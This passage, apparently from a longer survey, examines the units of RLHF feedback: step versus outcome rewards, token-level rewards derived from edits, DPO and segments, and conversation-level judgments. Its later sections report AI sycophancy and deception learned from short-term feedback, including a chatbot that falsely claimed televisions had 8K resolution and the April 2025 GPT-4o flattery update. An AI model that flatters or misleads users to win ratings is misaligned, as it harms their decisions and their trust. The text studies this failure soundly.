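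The two theorems are compatible because their assumptions differ. Jia and colleagues assume coverage stays bounded, while in Emadi's setting $C$ grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Jia and colleagues add up rewards, so a good step raises the total even if others are bad. Emadi counts an outcome as a success only if every step is right, so a chain of 100 steps that are each 99 percent reliable succeeds 37 percent of the time. Jia and colleagues also ask how well a new model will do overall, whereas Emadi asks whether a particular early step was good.

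A third result lies between them. In his doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) finds that the advantage of step feedback grows roughly as $n/\log n$ for a chain of $n$ steps, provided that no step is redundant. Ignoring constant factors, step feedback would need about 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100. This gap is large in practice but far from exponential, so it is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, who ignore differences of this size.

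Which theorem describes a real model depends on how much of the wording matters and how fast the evidence fades, and both must be measured. On short problems where a bad step usually ruins the answer, Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model learned to recognize bad steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal reason to expect this result. If a model learns to predict outcomes accurately by reasoning through a solution, and correct steps largely determine the outcome, then its reasoning must contain information about which steps are correct. The argument fails if the model can guess the outcome from superficial clues, or if the steps and the outcome are only loosely connected, as they were in many of the agent runs.

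### Why a proof step is easier to judge than a sentence of advice

A labeler can judge a step in a math solution from the problem and the earlier steps, without reading the rest. If the step "So the shop took $16 off the price" is false, nothing later in the solution can make it true. Judging each step separately therefore loses little information. Because one false step can invalidate the whole argument, the step labels are also strong evidence of the whole solution's quality.

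The reassurance that opens the painkiller answer, by contrast, is harmful only if the next sentence doesn't qualify it. A labeler who stopped at the first error might mark the reassurance wrong without reading the next sentence. Similarly, an essay that grants its opponent's best point looks weak until the reader reaches the reply. The value of these sentences depends on what follows, so nobody can judge them before reading further.

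Some steps in mathematics are more like the sentences of advice. Step 2 of solution B, "Twenty percent of $80 is $16," is true but doesn't help. Lightman and colleagues created the neutral label for such cases, and they saw why it mattered early in their project. At that stage, labelers judged several possible next steps at a time, and the solution continued from a random positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Some solutions then got stuck, adding one reasonable remark after another without getting closer to an answer.

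*SCOPE-RL* (2026) further divides the steps of correct solutions into useful steps, mechanical steps, redundant steps, reversions and errors, and only useful steps raise the reward. A language model assigns these labels after reading the whole solution, because a substitution in algebra may look pointless until a step ten lines later uses it. So even in a proof, a person can judge from the earlier steps whether a step is true, but often not whether it is useful.

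An error that the model later corrects causes a different problem. Suppose solution B continued: "But 20 percent off $96 is $76.80, not $80, so this is wrong. The jacket must have cost $100." The third step is still false, and an accurate process reward model would score it near zero. Taking either the product or the minimum of the step scores would then reject a solution that ends correctly. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports the opposite error in labels from completions, which overrate wrong steps when the model reflects and recovers.

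Under Fan and colleagues' rule, every step that depends on an error also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated, and the correction itself earns +1. This is sensible, but it makes a label depend on a step's place in the run as well as its content. How much a corrected error should count depends on what the output is for. The error may confuse a student who reads solution B as a lesson, but it doesn't affect someone who wants only the price. Some of an agent's errors are permanent, such as deleting the wrong file or sending an email to the wrong person. A narrow judgment that such a step was harmful remains right even if the agent later apologizes and completes the task.

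*Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that step feedback helps even in writing, where it should help least. The experiment compared two ways of training models to write long reports. In one, the model received a single reward for the whole document. In the other, it wrote eight versions of each paragraph, and a language model scored them on how well they followed the outline, fitted the preceding text and addressed the question. Paragraph rewards produced better documents with all three models tested, and raised the overall score of the largest from 35.85 to 38.84. Rewarding every paragraph with the sum of the paragraph scores worked less well, which suggests that the gain came from telling the model which paragraphs were good.

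The setup made paragraphs unusually easy to judge separately. Each report had an outline before the model began, so every paragraph had a known purpose, much like a step in a proof. The scorer also received the preceding text, so it could penalize repeated points. But it didn't receive the text that followed, and a paragraph earned nothing for making later ones better. Xu and colleagues' analysis treats the rewards of other paragraphs as interference, which is right only if a paragraph doesn't affect the value of those that follow.

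The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the paragraphs during training and the finished reports in the test. A second model ranked the methods in the same order, which makes it less likely that the trained models had only learned to write what Gemini scores highly. No people compared the reports. Researchers would have to ask readers to choose between complete reports, including some written without an outline, to find out whether rewarding individual paragraphs sacrifices qualities that only show in the whole report, such as an argument that builds over several pages.

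## Do people have preferences about tokens, or are token rewards inferred?

Developers almost never ask people to judge single tokens, and for many tokens the question would make no sense. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* points out that the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1 includes fragments such as "Brit," "cod" and "redd," whose contribution depends on the tokens that follow. An annotator who sees "cod" can't tell whether the model will write "coding" or "codeine."

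Many training methods nevertheless use a reward for every token, which developers have to obtain in some other way.

### Marks and edits

Human annotators usually mark passages much longer than a token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* describes the feedback that Wu and colleagues collected as token-level human annotation, but the smallest units in that experiment were the stretches of text between punctuation marks. A program can copy a passage's label onto every token in it, but an annotator who marks "it can raise your blood pressure" as repetitive has not expressed an opinion about the word "your."

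Edits can be more precise. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, propose changing as little as possible in a poor answer to make it better, then comparing the two versions. Suppose a model wrote that a painkiller is safe "for years" and an editor changes "years" to "days." The reward model scores an answer by the average of its token rewards. If both versions have $T$ tokens and the unchanged tokens keep their rewards, those tokens cancel:

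$$\text{score gap} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\sum_{\text{new tokens}} r - \sum_{\text{replaced tokens}} r\right)$$

The edit therefore shows that "days" is better than "years" in this sentence. It doesn't show how good either word is, and an edit that changes five words at once doesn't show which changes mattered.

Xu and colleagues designed the method for human or machine editors, but in their experiment the language model Claude-2 made the edits. Claude also judged the trained models' answers against those of a fixed reference model.

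| Training data | Reward given for | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | Whole answer | 46.5% |
| Edited answers | Whole answer | 51.2% |
| Edited answers | Each token | 51.6% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points. The edited data account for 4.7 points of the improvement and the token rewards for 0.4, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Reinforcement learning with token rewards reached its best result in two hours instead of four, but the four-hour run used the ordinary data, so the edits may also explain some of the speedup.

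### Labels from another model

In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) had a version of GPT-4 score every sentence of an answer on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. They chose sentences because shorter pieces are hard to assess accurately, even for a language model. During training, each sentence's score sets the weight of all the tokens in it.

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) assigns rewards to individual tokens. A strong language model first marked which parts of sample answers were relevant to a given criterion, and the researchers trained a smaller model to predict these marks. In a new answer, the relevant tokens get extra credit if the answer meets the criterion and extra blame if it doesn't. A rule or another language model decides whether the criterion is met. The whole answer also gets its own reward.

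This works well for criteria about particular words. If a user asks for a story without the word "ride" and the model uses it, the method assigns the blame to "ride" and the words beside it. But for an instruction to write everything in capitals, the smaller model marks every token as relevant, even the correctly capitalized ones in a partly lower-case answer. The method then rescales the token rewards within each answer, so when all tokens are equally relevant, none gets extra credit or blame.

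Putting the credit in the right place helped. Models trained this way met all of a prompt's requirements 2.5 percentage points more often, on average, than the strongest models trained with whole-answer rewards alone. In a test of checkable instructions, one model met every requirement in 85.2 percent of prompts when credit was weighted by predicted relevance, compared with 83.0 percent with equal weights and 70.4 percent with random weights. But on a second test, random weights did no worse than equal ones.

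The user who bans "ride" has a preference about a single word, which is rare. But she expresses it as a rule for the story, and the token labels come from models that infer where the rule applies.

### From comparisons to token rewards

A developer can also get token rewards without a human or machine labeling parts of an answer. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons of whole answers, produces a number for each token as a by-product.

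Their derivation treats writing as a series of decisions. The situation $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Adding the token to the text gives the next situation, $s_{t+1}$, with no element of luck. Each token has a hidden reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and people choose between answers according to the totals:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{A} r(s_t, a_t) - \sum_{B} r(s_t, a_t)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

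This is the Bradley-Terry formula with sums of token rewards in place of whole-answer scores.

The language model should earn a high total without drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. A standard result gives the probabilities with which the best possible model, $\pi^*$, picks its tokens:

$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = e^{\left(Q^*(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_t)\right)/\beta}$$

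As with the delivery van, $V^*$ measures the prospects from a situation and $Q^*$ the prospects after a particular action. Here both also include the price of drifting and a bonus for keeping some variety in the choice of tokens. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = Q^*(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_t)$$

The prospects after a token consist of its own reward, a term for the reference model and the prospects from the next situation:

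$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

Substituting this into the previous equation and moving the reference term to the left gives the token reward:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The left side is easy to compute because it needs only the probabilities that two models give the same token. With $\beta = 1$, a token scores 0.69 if the trained model makes it twice as probable as the other model does, and −0.69 if it makes it half as probable.

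When these log-ratios are added up over an answer, the intermediate values of $V^*$ cancel, just as they did for sentence contributions. A finished answer has no further prospects, so the total is the sum of the hidden rewards minus $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the prompt. Both answers start from the same prompt, so that term disappears from the comparison:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{A} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \sum_{B} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\right)$$

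DPO adjusts the language model until this formula fits the annotators' choices as well as possible.

The resulting scores can help locate errors. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and inserted two errors, changing the salary offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The log-ratios of a model trained on comparisons of summaries changed mostly at the two errors. This is an illustration rather than a test, since the researchers picked the example and nobody asked people to judge the individual words.

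### Many token rewards fit the same comparisons

Suppose the user asks how long the painkiller is safe, and the model can reply "Only for days" or "Only for years." Each word is one token, and about 88 percent of annotators prefer the first reply. In the Bradley-Terry model, that means a gap of 2 between the totals. Here are two sets of token rewards that produce it:

| Token | First set | Second set |
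|---|---|---|
| Only | 0 | 3 |
| for | 0 | −1 |
| days | 1 | −1 |
| years | −1 | −3 |
| **Total for "Only for days"** | **1** | **1** |
| **Total for "Only for years"** | **−1** | **−1** |

The first set gives "days" a good score and "Only" a score of zero, while the second gives "Only" an excellent score and "days" a bad one. The totals are the same in both sets, as with the sentence scores in the painkiller answer, so we can't tell which set is right by comparing the two replies.

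Potential-based shaping turns the first set into the second, using a potential of 3 after "Only," 2 after "Only for" and 0 at the end. The comparisons show that "days" is 2 points better than "years" after "Only for," because the replies differ only in that word, but they can't show what either word is worth by itself.

Collecting more comparisons of this kind wouldn't help. When Knox and colleagues ask whether preferences can identify a reward function, they imagine an infinite set of comparisons and require only that the recovered function lead to the same behavior as the true one. That standard makes sense for training, but a researcher who wants to know whether people like the word "days" needs the true function, or at least one that matches it in more than the behavior it leads to.

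DPO does return a single set of token scores, but they depend partly on the reference model. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model always begins "Only for," then writes "days" or "years" with equal probability. With the totals in the table, the scores, which are log-ratios, are 0.57 for "days" and −1.43 for "years." If the reference model already writes "days" 90 percent of the time, the scores become 0.09 and −1.91. The annotators' preferences and the gap of 2 between the scores are the same in both cases. The score for "days" falls because its probability starts higher and has less room to rise.

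Even the score of a whole answer has no fixed zero under the Bradley-Terry model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a related model by adding labels that record whether each answer exceeds two fixed quality thresholds. These labels fix the level of the whole-answer score, but they don't determine how to divide it among the tokens.

### Partial scores as forecasts

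An ordinary reward model also returns a score after every token, but developers use only the last one in training. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, from Meta, describes the earlier scores as noise and trains the model to make them useful. It adds one penalty for the squared difference between each earlier score and the final score, and another for jumps between neighboring scores. The first penalty is smallest when each earlier score equals the average final score of answers that begin with the same tokens.

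The method made a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B much better at judging unfinished answers. When the reward model saw only the first half of each answer, its accuracy at predicting the answer labeled as better rose from 51.1 to 84.7 percent. Its accuracy on complete answers barely changed, from 92.6 to 92.5 percent. In one example, an answer listed the Fibonacci numbers but had 10 where 8 belonged. The score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed.

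The paper warns that partial scores express the expected outcome and "not intrinsic prefix quality." The change in score at a token therefore isn't a token reward, though it looks like one, because the expected outcome depends on who finishes the text. In the earlier example, the reassurance that opens the painkiller answer scored 3.5 as a forecast. It would score 5 for a model that always includes the qualification and −1 for one that always stops before it, even though the annotators' values are the same in all three cases.

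The clearest benefit was lower memory use and shorter training time. Reinforcement learning often uses a separate network to predict the final score from an unfinished answer, and the new reward model could also do this. Using it for both scoring and prediction, without further training, cut peak memory by 27 percent and the time per training step by 19 percent, while the trained models reached similar reward scores. A language model judged answers from a version with a small trainable addition better than the standard method's in 33.7 percent of cases and worse in 34.3 percent.

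Forecasts learned from outcomes also seem to lack information that step labels contain. On a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, the method scored 44.9, while a reward model trained on step labels scored 78.3. But the second model was nine times as large, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

### Dividing one score among sentences and tokens

*S2T-RLHF* divides an answer's score among its sentences. It replaces each sentence with several variants and estimates the sentence's influence from the changes in the reward model's score. A formula from bargaining theory turns these estimates into shares, and a small network then sets each token's share.

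Because all the shares are positive, the repeated warning gets some credit if the full painkiller answer scores 1.0, even though the answer scored 2.0 without it in the earlier example. The paper defends this as fair, since concentrating the reward on one sentence could suppress others that the answer needs. But if the shares were read as a record of what annotators liked, they would be wrong about the repeated warning.

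The paper calls deriving token rewards directly from one overall score "ill-posed" and argues that very fine rewards can amplify noise in the reward model. In its experiments, a version that adjusted only the token shares was more prone to instability early in training, especially at high learning rates, than a version that divided the score only among sentences.

The evidence that sentences also lead to better answers is mixed, because the result depends on the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the token-only version came closer to the full method, losing by about 49 to 42 percent, while the sentence-only version lost by 54.5 to 35.4 percent. With a reward model as the judge, the sentence-only version came closer, losing by 49.5 to 44.6 percent, while the token-only version lost by about 52 to 44 percent.

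### Learned segments

*Segmenting Text* uses a unit between the token and the sentence. It starts a new segment wherever the language model's prediction of the next token is unusually uncertain. The idea is that the rest of a phrase is easier to predict than its beginning, so the segments should be meaningful phrases, some of them about twenty tokens long. The reward model scores each segment and is trained so that the average of these scores fits ordinary comparisons of whole answers.

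The researchers trained the same small model, Phi3-mini, with rewards for four units. They used three tests in which a language model judges the answers. The first two measure a win rate against another model, adjusted for length only in the first, and the third gives a score out of 10.

| Unit rewarded | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.9% | 25.1% | 7.33 |
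| Whole answer | 27.1% | 31.3% | 7.46 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% | 7.51 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 7.65 |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 7.58 |

Segments did best on every test. The "sentences" were often only clauses, because the program also split the text at commas and colons. Tokens did worse than whole answers on Arena-Hard in this experiment, but better on all three tests when the researchers repeated it with two other models. Segments did best with those models too, though only slightly for one of them on MT-Bench, where it scored 7.15 with segments, 7.13 with tokens and 7.11 with whole answers.

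All these rewards came from the same kind of label, a person's or a model's choice between two complete answers, so the differences in the table can't come from labels on parts of an answer.

A further experiment suggests that the segment scores didn't explain those choices any better either. When the researchers averaged the scores into a single reward at the end of each answer, the trained model scored 27.2 percent on AlpacaEval, about the same as with an ordinary reward model, and did slightly worse on the other two tests. The advantage appeared only when each segment received its own reward.

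Using segments also changed the training target, so easier learning may not fully explain the results. The reward model learned from the average of the segment scores, while reinforcement learning maximized their sum. These can rank answers differently. For example, an answer with one segment worth 3 has a higher average but a lower sum than an answer with four segments worth 1 each. The researchers adjusted the scale by comparing each segment's score with typical scores at the same point in an answer. Without any such adjustment, the AlpacaEval result fell from 31.1 to 19.6 percent, far below the result for whole-answer rewards. Because the ranking of units depends this much on scaling, it is weak evidence about people's preferences.

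### When one reward for the whole answer is enough

A developer may not need token rewards if they only redistribute a judgment of the whole answer. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that one reward per answer gives the right training signal on average, whatever the true token rewards are.

Let $R$ be the score of the whole answer. For each token, training uses $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, the change to the model's parameters that makes the token more probable. A simple algorithm multiplies this change by $R$ for every token in the answer:

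$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

$J$ is the average reward that the model earns, and the theorem says that this formula gives the correct direction for increasing it.

Giving every token the same credit looks crude. A token should get credit for its own reward and for those that follow, but $R$ also includes the rewards of earlier tokens, which the current choice can't affect. These earlier rewards add up to some number $c$, which is the same whichever token the model writes next. Averaged over all the tokens it could write, their effect is

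$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\, c\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s_t) = c\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum can't change. The undeserved credit cancels over many answers.

The theorem assumes that an answer's score is the sum of its true token rewards, with later rewards discounted if the developer uses a discount factor. This is a much weaker condition than assuming that isolated judgments add up, because a token's reward may depend on everything before it. Without discounting, any score for a whole answer meets this condition, since the last token's reward could equal the whole score and the other rewards could be zero. The theorem also assumes that the answers come from the current version of the model. Common algorithms use each batch of answers for several updates, so the theorem describes them only approximately.

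The most important limitation is that the result concerns averages. Suppose an answer contains 100 independent choices, each worth 1 point or −1 with equal probability. A good choice raises the total by 2 points compared with a bad one, but the other 99 choices typically move it by about 10. A learner that sees only totals would need roughly 400 answers to distinguish the effect of one choice from chance, while a learner with accurate rewards for each choice could do it with two answers.

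He et al. recognize this problem and derive a way to reduce the noise. They credit each token with the change it makes to the expected final score, which is also what the Meta reward model estimates. Measuring that change by finishing the answer many times from each point would take a lot of computation, so they suggest doing it at selected points and interpolating. In general, they advise focusing on improving the reward for the whole answer.

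Methods with token rewards may succeed because of the finer unit or because they bring in new information. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the gain came mostly from the information, since the edited answers helped almost as much with a single reward per answer. *Rubrics to Tokens* adds information about where each criterion applies. Even when a method uses only comparisons of whole answers, token rewards can make learning faster or steadier, which can produce a better model when the training budget is limited.

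Such an improvement is not evidence that people value particular tokens. The two sets of rewards for "Only for days" differ on whether "days" is good or bad. But if each token gets credit for its own reward and all later ones, both sets push the model toward "days" by the same amount on average, because both put it 2 points above "years."

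## Is a single response itself too narrow a unit?

A single response is a larger unit than a sentence, but it is only a small part of a fifty-reply conversation, a week-long task, or months of daily use. Judging responses one at a time can therefore go wrong in the same way as judging sentences one at a time.

### Small gains that add up to a loss

Suppose a user shows a chatbot one draft after another of her novel, and the model can add a little flattery to each reply. She enjoys it, so a flattering reply is worth 0.2 points more to her than a plain one. But she also learns to discount the model's praise, so each flattering reply makes every later reply worth 0.01 points less. Compared with a plain conversation, $n$ flattering replies are worth

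$$0.2\,n - 0.01 \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The fraction is the number of pairs of an earlier and a later reply, and each pair lowers the total by 0.01. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals.

| Flattering replies | Pleasure | Lost trust | Total | Annotators who would choose flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 10 | 2.00 | −0.45 | 1.55 | 82% |
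| 50 | 10.00 | −12.25 | −2.25 | 10% |

Annotators prefer flattery when they compare single replies, but prefer conversations without it when they compare fifty replies at a time. The margin in favor of flattery is even larger over ten replies, so a slightly broader unit would make the problem worse. The total margin doesn't turn negative until after the 41st reply.

Showing annotators the earlier conversation would not help either. If two versions of the fiftieth reply both follow 49 flattering ones, each is worth 0.49 less than it would have been after plain replies, so the flattering version still wins by 0.2. *MUSIC* (2025), which trains reward models for conversations, reports that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single exchanges or of conversations that differ only in the last turn. Such data would not reflect the lost trust unless annotators anticipated it.

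### A month with a warmer model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) tested whether the appeal of a friendly model lasts. The researchers enrolled 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship. Each participant used one version throughout and rated it from 0 to 100 after every session.

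In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. People didn't find the warm versions more helpful, and a month of using them had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will like this behavior later. But the preferred version's lead shrank without reversing, so preferences in the first session ranked the versions correctly but exaggerated the difference. If the trend continued, the lead would disappear after about 11 more sessions, but the experiment ended before then.

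### Judging advice after seeing the result

Feedback can also come too early to show whether advice was good. *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared feedback that an evaluator gives immediately with feedback given after seeing simulated consequences.

In their main setting, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features and prices of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. She then buys one product or none. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement is worth −1. Buying the cheapest suitable product is worth 1, and buying a more expensive suitable one is worth less.

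The large language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, simulated the outcome and compared pairs of conversations. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these comparisons to train smaller models as chatbots. In one condition, the simulated customer judged the conversations right after deciding what to buy. In the other, the simulated customer first saw how the purchase had turned out.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. In one example, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. One model ended with a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases were worth −0.71 on average. When trained with hindsight instead, the same model had a lower satisfaction score, 0.41, but the purchases were worth 0.18.

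Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Participants rated their satisfaction after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
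| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterward (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have thought the chatbots were about equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, that rating did not correlate significantly with the real value of the decision.

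People tested the chatbots but did not supply the training labels, and their purchases were imaginary. They learned the outcome within minutes, and it depended on one fact about the product. In both conditions the evaluator judged one shopping conversation, so the experiment shows the value of knowing how advice turned out, not the value of judging a longer stretch of text.

### When the model can influence the forecast

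Liang and colleagues explain the failure of immediate feedback by separating two effects of what a chatbot says. Its message $m$ affects what the customer does, $a_m$, and also what she believes about the world. Let $U(a, s)$ be the value of an action if the world is in state $s$. When she gives feedback at once, she reports the value she expects:

$$\text{foresight} = \sum_s b_m(s)\,U(a_m, s)$$

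Here $b_m(s)$ is the probability she gives to $s$ after reading the message. Hindsight feedback replaces her belief with a probability $P(s)$ that doesn't depend on the message:

$$\text{hindsight} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a_m, s)$$

Suppose a product page doesn't give a television's resolution, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is 8K. The television is worth 1 to the customer if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't. An honest chatbot tells her the odds are poor, so she buys nothing and gets 0. A boastful chatbot convinces her that the chance is 90 percent, so she buys the television, expecting it to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If she gives feedback immediately, she will rate the boastful chatbot higher. But the purchase is actually worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so feedback given in hindsight favors the honest one.

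The same problem arises when an annotator rates an opening sentence by what she expects to follow, except that here the model being rated can raise her expectations.

The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for hindsight to help. If it forecasts a 30 percent chance of 8K, the boast still scores only −0.4, but a forecast of 60 percent would reward the boast with a score of 0.2. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the forecast, because the simulator isn't given the chatbot's message. With the small chatbot model as the simulator, purchases were worth 0.12 on average, compared with 0.18 with the large simulator.

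They also prove a limit on the error that remains when an evaluator sees only the next $N$ steps of what happens. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the error in comparing two outcomes is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight and about 0.05 with 50. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is still about 60 with 50 steps. The guarantee is therefore weak when distant consequences matter almost as much as near ones, as they may for trust or emotional dependence.

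### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after relying on feedback that looked good in the short term. It began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and started restoring the earlier version four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

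The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favor agreeable replies. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

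The developers had also judged the update's changes separately. These included changes to memory, the use of feedback and the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others.

Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. It later called this the wrong decision. None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The trial had covered side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as well as button clicks, so a measure broader than a single reply can miss sycophancy too.

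OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily when collecting and using feedback. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when the metrics look good, and planned an optional early trial for users. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went further and called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

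This episode is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data than it may seem. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that removed only the new reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy that reward caused.

### Do ratings of single turns predict ratings of conversations?

If the average rating of the replies in a conversation predicted how people rate the whole conversation, developers could keep collecting ratings of single replies. Few recent studies report that comparison directly. In an older one, *What is wrong with you?* (2022), crowdworkers rated every chatbot reply in a set of conversations, and other people rated the conversations as wholes. Average reply ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with overall ratings, so they accounted for about a fifth of the variation in overall ratings. Differences in taste between the two groups of raters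 probably lowered the correlation.

How well reply ratings predict the overall verdict on a conversation also depends on who gives that verdict. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found that average reply ratings tracked outside raters' verdicts reasonably well but not users' own.

In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 employees of a technology company had 695 conversations with chatbots about their own tasks and problems. After each conversation, they rated the empathy of every reply from 1 to 5 and then rated the chatbot's empathy overall. Conversations with at least one poorly rated reply scored 0.66 points lower overall, after adjusting for the model, the user's characteristics and the topic.

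A plain average could hide such an effect, since one 2 among nine 4s lowers the average by only 0.2. But a conversation with one poor reply may have had other weak ones, so the 0.66 points may not be the effect of a single reply. Participants also gave the overall rating just after reviewing every reply, which may have made the poor ones stand out more.

For *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers rated single turns and then whole conversations that combined text and images. Reward models trained on either kind of rating could predict the other, but those trained on conversation ratings predicted turn ratings better than the reverse. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's overall preferences are more stable, while their preferences about a turn depend more on context. Yet they also found that modeling turn preferences was better at capturing what people valued than modeling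 conversation preferences directly. AI agents had written both sides of the conversations, so no rater was judging help with their own problem.

The closest match between turn scores and whole-conversation scores comes from *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which found that a language model's average turn scores closely tracked scores for complete mental health conversations. The model scored each reply with only the preceding user message as context, so its scores could not account for harm that depended on something the user had mentioned earlier.

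Judgments of single turns and of whole conversations can differ for good reasons. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) points out that people often misunderstand each other briefly and then clarify, which looks like failure only when a turn is judged in isolation. *TurnWise* (2026), which presents a test of conversational ability, reports from a reading of more than 200 conversations that many users refine one piece of work over several turns. Such a user may be content with a poor first draft if the fourth is right.

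### The cost of broader units

Broader units provide fewer labels for the same amount of text. Kirk and colleagues collected about 37,600 ratings of how engaging single sessions were, but at most one wellbeing result per person, at the end of the month. Long conversations are also hard to compare, since two of them may differ subtly in many places.

Annotators may also agree less when they rate more than a single response. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), annotators judged exchanges with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. When they rated single responses, their ratings correlated at 0.94 with each other and 0.76 with the users' own. When they rated the interaction so far, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.36.

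A rating of a whole conversation also doesn't show which replies led to it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue for rating each turn for this reason in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*. Their 115 participants rated 8,060 replies in 1,833 conversations and gave 16 percent of the replies a 3 or lower out of 5. A single score per conversation would not have identified those replies. Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each person one version of the model for a month. That design can show which version is better, but not which replies made it better.

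Outcomes that take months to measure may arrive too late to use. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a result that took six months would apply to a model two or three updates old.

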